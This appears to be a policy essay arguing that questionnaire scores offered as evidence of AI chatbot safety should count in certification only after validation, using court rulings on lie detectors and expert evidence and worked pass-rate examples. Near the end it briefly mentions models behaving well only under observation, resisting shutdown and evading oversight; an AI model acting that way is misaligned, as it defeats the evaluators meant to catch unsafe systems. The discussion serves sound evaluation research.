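Since January 2026, California has also required large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers choose the assessment methods, so if one relied on a questionnaire, readers of its summary might be the only people able to object.

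### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The two companies have recently given outside evaluators more access than these laws require. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

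In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

In Rhea and colleagues' terms, these are cooperative audits, or evaluations where nobody has set a requirement in advance. They avoid the main weakness of external audits, because insiders can see how the company built and tested the model. But the companies decide whom to admit, and they could decline to renew an agreement with a critic. A delay could also matter a great deal if the model were released before the report.

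The announced terms neither require psychometric evidence nor rule it out. If a company offered a model's trait scores as a reason for confidence, the evaluators would have to judge the scores' validity themselves, provided the question fell within their scope. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably ask for the test items, every prompt format and the individual answers, then compare the scores with the model's behaviour. Readers of the published report could repeat that check only if the redactions left in enough of this material.

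## The argument for a validation rule in AI audits

Outside evaluators such as METR may have to decide how to treat a trait score that a developer offers as a reason for confidence. None of the AI laws and standards specifies whether they should ignore the score, consider it or accept it as proof. Courts have faced similar decisions about scientific tests since at least the 1920s, and they treat admissibility, weight and sufficiency as separate questions.

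Evidence is admissible if the people deciding a case may see it. Its weight is how much it should influence them. The evidence as a whole is sufficient if it meets the standard of proof. For example, a witness who glimpsed a red car at dusk may testify, but her testimony deserves little weight and would not be sufficient by itself to convict the owner of a red car.

A certifier could likewise give a chatbot's agreeableness score some weight and still refuse a certificate because the evidence as a whole falls short. A developer who shows that the score is relevant still has to show that it deserves much weight, but the fact that it proves nothing by itself, as critics may show, is not enough reason for the certifier to ignore it.

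### Lie detectors and expert witnesses

*Frye's Backstory* (2014) tells the story of James Alphonso Frye, who confessed to a murder and then retracted the confession, and of William Moulton Marston, a psychologist who had invented a lie detector that measured blood pressure. The theory was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes effort, which raises blood pressure. Frye's lawyers wanted an expert to tell the jury Frye's test results. When the judge refused, they offered to have the test carried out in front of the jury, but the judge refused that too.

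In *Frye v. United States* (Van Orsdel, 1923), the appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal. It ruled that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The opinion is very short and cites no earlier cases, but most American courts followed it for the next 70 years. The rule measures how widely a technique is accepted rather than how well it works, and the result can depend on whose acceptance counts. Polygraph examiners, for instance, would probably have accepted the polygraph long before other psychologists did.

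The Supreme Court replaced this rule for federal courts in a case about Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Two families blamed the drug for their children's birth defects. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients and found no evidence of harm. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure, and new analyses of the published data. The lower courts excluded their evidence, partly because the new analyses had not appeared in a journal.

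Justice Blackmun (1993), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, wrote that the Federal Rules of Evidence had superseded general acceptance as the sole test. A trial judge must instead decide whether an expert's method is scientifically valid and applies to the facts of the case. The opinion suggests several factors to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
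- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- how often it gives wrong answers
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

The Court did not intend these as a checklist, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the families' experts could testify. It also required "fit", a valid connection between the science and the question in dispute. For example, astronomy can establish that the moon was full on a certain night. That fact helps show how dark the night was, but without further evidence it does not help decide whether someone behaved irrationally.

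Fit is close to the psychologists' principle that a test is valid only for particular uses. The legal term "reliable" can mislead, however, because judges use it to mean that scientific evidence is trustworthy. Blackmun explains in a footnote that this depends on scientific validity. A questionnaire that gives the same score every time is reliable to a psychologist but could still fail the legal standard.

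Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that the old rule no longer applied but objected that the new one would require judges to become "amateur scientists". He said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and he suspected that some other judges would not know either.

#### A complete ban on polygraph evidence

Five years later, the Court considered whether an authority may exclude a kind of test altogether. The Air Force had asked Edward Scheffer, an airman working as an informant on drug investigations, for a urine sample and a polygraph test. The polygraph examiner saw no deception when Scheffer denied using drugs, but the urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had not taken the drug knowingly and offered the polygraph result in support. The judge excluded the result because a military rule banned all polygraph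 evidence.

Eight justices upheld the military's ban on polygraph evidence in *United States v. Scheffer* (Thomas, 1998). The Court reasoned that the president, who makes the military's rules of evidence, could reasonably exclude the polygraph because scientists disagreed about its reliability. Some studies put its accuracy at around 87 percent, while others found it little better than a coin toss. Justice Thomas added that polygraph evidence might take over the jury's role in judging honesty and would lead to long side disputes about examiners and their questions. Only three other justices joined those parts of his opinion.

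Four of the justices who upheld the ban on polygraph evidence doubted that it was wise. Justice Kennedy, writing for the four, saw some tension between the ban and Daubert. He added that the government was inconsistent in calling polygraphs inaccurate while relying on them for security decisions. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, pointed out that the ban would exclude a polygraph result even if it were more accurate than the urine test that the court-martial admitted.

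Thomas answered the charge of inconsistency by saying that the government mainly used polygraphs to screen personnel, which has less severe consequences than using them as evidence in a criminal trial. This reply is partly fair, because a test too weak to settle a case may still help to decide whom to investigate. But being wrongly denied a job is also serious, and Congress had barred most private employers from screening personnel with polygraphs in 1988.

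### Why a regulator can set its own rules

Rules of evidence have to suit trials, in which jurors without special training reach a final decision about a past event. Blackmun acknowledged that scientists can keep revising their conclusions, but courts must resolve disputes "finally and quickly". He accepted that a judge who screens evidence will occasionally keep a genuine discovery from the jury.

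A regulator can employ specialists, ask for another study, approve a product for a narrower use, or withdraw approval later. It also has to predict conduct rather than reconstruct a past event. American agencies generally do not have to follow the courts' rules of evidence in their hearings. A regulator therefore has less reason than a judge to keep weak evidence from its staff.

However, it has more reason to limit what such evidence can support. Blackmun expected lawyers to challenge "shaky but admissible evidence" through cross-examination and contrary evidence, but most audits have no opposing lawyer. The developer supplies the material and may be paying the auditor who reviews it, and the public sees only the result. If the auditor gives a score too much weight, there may be nobody else who can object.

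Even courts with opposing lawyers have struggled to separate admissibility from weight. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, recounts that many federal courts had treated the requirements for expert evidence as questions of weight for the jury. A 2023 amendment therefore clarified that the party offering the evidence must show that the evidence probably meets those requirements. Auditors could make the same mistake by agreeing to consider an unvalidated score "for what it is worth" without determining how much weight it deserves.

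The same committee has drafted a rule for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, such as a program's judgment that two paintings are by the same artist. That party would have to show that the output came from a reliable method. The questions in the draft's notes include whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. In May 2026 the committee decided to study the draft further instead of publishing it for new comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

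### The argument

The argument for a validation rule has four premises:

1. A certificate that relies on a questionnaire score uses the score as a proxy for conduct.
2. In hiring, a test's reputation and professional origin proved poor substitutes for evidence that it worked for the use in question.
3. Questionnaires given to language models lack the same evidence.
4. The party that relies on a score is best placed to supply the evidence.

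A score should therefore carry weight in a certification decision only if the party relying on it has shown that it is valid for that use. Evaluators could still look at unvalidated scores, researchers could publish them, and developers could use them internally.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes a similar proposal for claims that AI systems produce about people. In its main example, an employer uses a model that accurately predicts how long new employees will stay. Managers read a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant. The evidence supports the prediction, but it does not show that the model measures diligence or that rejecting low scorers improves hiring. The proposal would require the institution to write a "Validity Case" that states each claim, the evidence for it and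 the uses the evidence permits.

A safety certificate for a chatbot can involve the same leaps in reasoning. The developer infers an agreeable character from questionnaire answers, then infers safe behaviour from that character, and decides to release the chatbot on that basis.

#### The score as a proxy

A chatbot's answers to a questionnaire harm nobody, so they matter to a certifier only as evidence of how the chatbot behaves with users. Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) adopts the principle from medicine that a proxy supports a claim about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned.

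A certificate could avoid making a claim about a model's conduct by stating only that the model scored 4.2 on a named inventory on a certain date. That would be accurate, but few buyers would find it useful, and many would probably read it as a claim about conduct anyway.

The premise also applies to other tests. A hundred staged conversations are a proxy for the millions a chatbot will have with users, although they resemble those conversations much more closely than a questionnaire does. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) notes that many benchmarks presented as safety tests correlate strongly with general capability, so a high score may show only that a model is capable. If a validation rule covered only questionnaires, a developer could switch to a benchmark with no better evidence behind it. The rule should therefore cover every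 kind of test, but require less evidence for tests that closely resemble the conduct they are meant to predict.

#### Reputation as a substitute for evidence

The hiring record supports this premise. Albemarle's tests came from established publishers, but the company could not show that they suited its jobs. Publishers of integrity tests reported correlations between test scores and job performance about twice as high as those other researchers found. In the Netherlands, after decades of public reviews, most tests were still rated insufficient on criterion validity, mainly because nobody had done the research.

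But a good reputation has some value. The best-known personality inventories predict job performance slightly, and Daubert kept peer review and general acceptance among its factors. An auditor could sensibly use reputation to choose which questionnaires to study first, but reputation cannot supply an error rate for a particular decision. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion would presume that many hiring tests are job-related, but it defends the presumption mainly on constitutional grounds and does not show that plausible tests usually work.

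#### The gap in model questionnaires

The gap is probably wider for models than for job applicants. Personality tests predict job performance weakly but positively on average, whereas model questionnaires have often predicted behaviour no better than chance. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras intends his questionnaire as a probe of how training shapes the way models describe themselves, not as a predictor of behaviour. He says that claims about a model's caution or helpfulness should rest on rated samples of its behaviour.

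Kocielnik and colleagues found that questions about a specific task sometimes predicted behaviour in that task, so the premise, though true of the questionnaires in general, may be false of a particular one. Unlike a ban, a rule that requires validation can allow for such exceptions.

#### Who can supply the evidence

A developer can see unreleased versions, training details and records of real conversations that outsiders usually cannot. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that lawsuits over AI frequently stall over access to evidence, and proposes a test to help courts decide when the side that controls the evidence must share it. A validation rule would avoid much of this dispute, because a developer that kept its evidence secret would get no credit for the score.

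This is the weakest premise as it stands. Researchers need dozens of models from many developers to find out whether high-scoring models behave better than low-scoring ones, but one company has only its own. An independent institute with ordinary paid access to many models could do that study better. The developer also has an obvious interest in the result.

The premise is more convincing if it covers only who loses when evidence is missing. The developer chose to rely on the score, so it should bear that risk, but it need not run the study itself. Several developers could pay an institute to run one study and publish the results, and each could then show that its own model resembles those in the sample. Mukundan and colleagues divide the work similarly. The provider supplies evidence of what a system can do, and the organisation that uses the system has to show that this evidence applies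 locally.

### Objections

#### A model is not an applicant

American law requires employers to justify tests that exclude members of protected groups. Extending that requirement to tests of chatbots may seem odd, because a chatbot has no race, sex or career.

The objection is correct about the law. Title VII requires validation only when a test has an adverse impact, so it contains no general duty to validate that AI regulators could borrow. Mukundan and colleagues also base their proposal on human dignity and privacy, drawing on a 2017 ruling of India's Supreme Court, but neither principle entitles a model to a fair test.

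A validation rule for AI audits needs a different justification, based on protecting people who rely on the certificate. An employer that hires with a useless test suffers much of the harm itself, through poor performance. When a developer gets a certificate for an unsafe chatbot, much of the harm falls on users, who did not choose the test and cannot check it. For the same reason, the rule should cover certificates but not research. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes a similar distinction, calling weak validity a problem of scientific quality in academic comparisons but "a governance failure" in safety certification.

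#### Models are cheap to retest

An auditor can run a chatbot under different conditions as often as it likes, whereas Albemarle could not repeatedly hire the same worker that way. One might conclude that auditors do not need rules designed for when data were scarce.

Because runs are cheap, auditors can average out random variation, try many prompt formats and collect large samples of behaviour. But the data still describe only one model, and repeating a biased questionnaire does not remove its bias.

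Running a model is cheap, which also makes it easier to skip the questionnaire and test behaviour directly. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful reply to 1 percent of test prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5 percent. Kaur calculates that if 520 prompts produce no harmful reply, the odds that the tested model is dangerous fall about fourteenfold. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result lowers the odds by only 23 percent. Kaur assumes that the prompts are roughly independent of one another.

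A questionnaire therefore adds little for common harms, and researchers could hardly validate one for very rare harms. It is most likely to be useful for harms between these extremes, where a behavioural test is feasible but expensive, perhaps because people have to rate long conversations. Researchers could run the behavioural test on a sample of models and use the questionnaire to predict the results for others.

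#### Versions change

A validation study of today's models may be out of date within months. Results can differ greatly even between models from the same developer. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the tasks in the same conversation, the average correlation between them was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This is a serious practical problem, but it affects the certificate as much as the validation study, because a certificate relies on evidence that may no longer describe the current version. Mukundan and colleagues would have institutions name in advance the changes that require new validation, such as a new model or workflow. Partial retesting may be enough after a small update, but for a newly trained model an auditor would need evidence that the relation between scores and conduct had held across earlier generations. If that relation had changed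 unpredictably between generations, the auditor should give the new model's score no weight.

#### Documentation deters useful tests

Critics of the Uniform Guidelines object to the cost of documenting a study. A similar burden on AI audits could favour the largest developers and discourage small research groups from trying new methods.

A regulator can keep the file short. For most scores, it would need only:

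- the claim about conduct and the decision that depends on it
- the models tested, with their versions and settings
- every questionnaire, prompt format and outcome the researchers tried
- the rule for scoring the behaviour, fixed before the study
- the rates of wrong passes and wrong failures at the proposed cut-off.

Competent researchers would record all this anyway. The study itself costs far more than the file, and some useful questionnaires might never get such a study. That loss would be limited, because developers and researchers could still use those questionnaires for anything except certification.

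#### The rule may produce only paperwork

Developers might fill in the forms without learning anything about their models. Mukundan and colleagues concede that "a completed template alone provides no assurance" and that nobody has yet tested whether their proposal improves decisions. New York's bias audits are a discouraging precedent, since few employers published one and the city rarely found violations.

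A validation rule is less likely to become a paperwork exercise if it requires a test result instead of a description of procedures, because a developer cannot satisfy it with well-written documents. An auditor could keep some models and situations hidden from the developer, use questionnaire scores to predict how those models will behave in those situations, and publish how many predictions were wrong.

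The regulator also has to act on bad results. Under Mukundan and colleagues' proposal, an institution would have to withdraw or reformulate a claim with no defensible meaning. If a meaningful claim had too little support, the institution would have to get more evidence, use the claim more narrowly or stop relying on it. If new evidence contradicted a claim already in use, the institution would have to suspend that use and reconsider past decisions. It is uncertain whether a regulator would enforce such rules against a large AI company, however they are worded.

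### An agreeableness score as evidence of safety

Suppose a company wants a safety certificate for a companion chatbot and submits the chatbot's high score for agreeableness. The company argues that an agreeable chatbot will treat vulnerable users kindly.

The certifier would first have to define "unsafe", for example as encouraging self-harm in more than a set share of staged conversations. It should also consider that a high agreeableness score might predict harm rather than safety. Agreeable people tend to be kind, but they also tend to go along with others, and a chatbot that goes along with a desperate user's plan could be very dangerous.

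Suppose researchers study 100 models, 20 of them unsafe by this definition. Of the safe models, 80 percent pass the questionnaire, as do 40 percent of the unsafe ones.

| | Safe models | Unsafe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Fail | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20 percent to 11 percent (8 of 72), and a failure raises it to 43 percent (12 of 28), so the score deserves some weight. The score is useful because safe and unsafe models pass at different rates, a point Kaur also makes about attempts to provoke harmful replies. If the company advertised only that 80 percent of safe models pass, a buyer could not tell whether the test worked, because 80 percent of unsafe models might pass too.

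If the certifier approved every model that passed, 8 of the 72 certificates would go to unsafe chatbots. That is better than approving all 100 models, but a certifier that tolerates at most one unsafe model in a hundred would need much stronger evidence.

If a regulator banned every model that failed, 16 of the 28 banned models, more than half, would be safe. The regulator might accept that many mistaken bans to prevent a very severe harm.

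**Choosing models for further tests.** Suppose the certifier can examine only 28 of the 100 models closely. If it picks the 28 that failed, it will examine 12 of the 20 unsafe models, compared with 5 or 6 if it picks at random. The figures support this use well, as long as the certifier does not treat the other 72 as cleared, because 8 of them are unsafe.

A certifier could also use the questionnaire alongside a direct test of behaviour. Suppose the behavioural test passes 95 percent of safe models and 10 percent of unsafe ones. Used alone, it would pass 78 models, 2 of them unsafe (2.6 percent). If the certifier also required a pass on the questionnaire, and the two tests made unrelated mistakes, about 62 models would pass both. This would halve the share of unsafe models, to 1.3 percent, but reject 15 more safe ones. If the models that behave well under observation also tend to describe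 themselves agreeably, the questionnaire would help less or not at all.

The same reasoning applies to repeated tests. If five passes were independent evidence, they would lower the chance that a model is unsafe to under 1 percent. But a chatbot that passes because of how its developer trained it will probably pass every time, so a second pass adds almost no evidence to the first.

These figures are less certain than they look because the study included only 20 unsafe models. The true share of unsafe models that pass could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent, which would make 6 to 16 percent of passing models unsafe. That second share also depends on how common unsafe models are. If half of all models were unsafe, a third of those that passed would be unsafe.

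Without a validation study, the certifier would not know either pass rate and could not do any of these calculations. It would have only the company's high score and a plausible account of how that score relates to kindness.

### The alternatives to a validation rule

A regulator could exclude questionnaire scores altogether, as the military excluded polygraphs. A ban would be clear and inexpensive, and it would avoid disputes about items and prompt formats. It would also change few decisions today, since the published studies give little support for certifying a model on its questionnaire score. But as Justice Stevens pointed out in Scheffer, a complete ban excludes good evidence along with bad. Nobody would have a commercial reason to develop a better questionnaire if regulators would never accept one.

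At the other extreme, a regulator could let auditors decide how much weight to give any score. An expert might notice something useful that a rule would have discarded. This works best when auditors are skilled, independent and required to explain their decisions publicly. It works badly when developers can choose their auditors, because the auditors who give developers' scores the most weight will get the most business.

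Pressure to accept weak evidence may be strongest where better tests do not exist. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Without a better test, a certifier might be tempted to rely on a questionnaire that asks a model whether it would resist being shut down. If nobody has validated the answers, the certifier should state that it has no adequate evidence.

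A more promising alternative is to use unvalidated scores only to decide what to test further. Woodworth designed his First World War questionnaire for this purpose, with a high score leading to an interview with a psychiatrist. An auditor who sees a strange answer about deception could likewise run more tests for deception. If the answer was misleading, the auditor has wasted some time but has not approved or rejected anything.

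This policy is safe only if auditors never skip tests because a model scored well. If they run fewer tests on agreeable chatbots, the questionnaire is helping to certify those chatbots, and in the example above it would help certify eight unsafe ones. The policy is also compatible with a validation rule, which would let auditors use any score to add tests but require a study before they could use a score to replace one.
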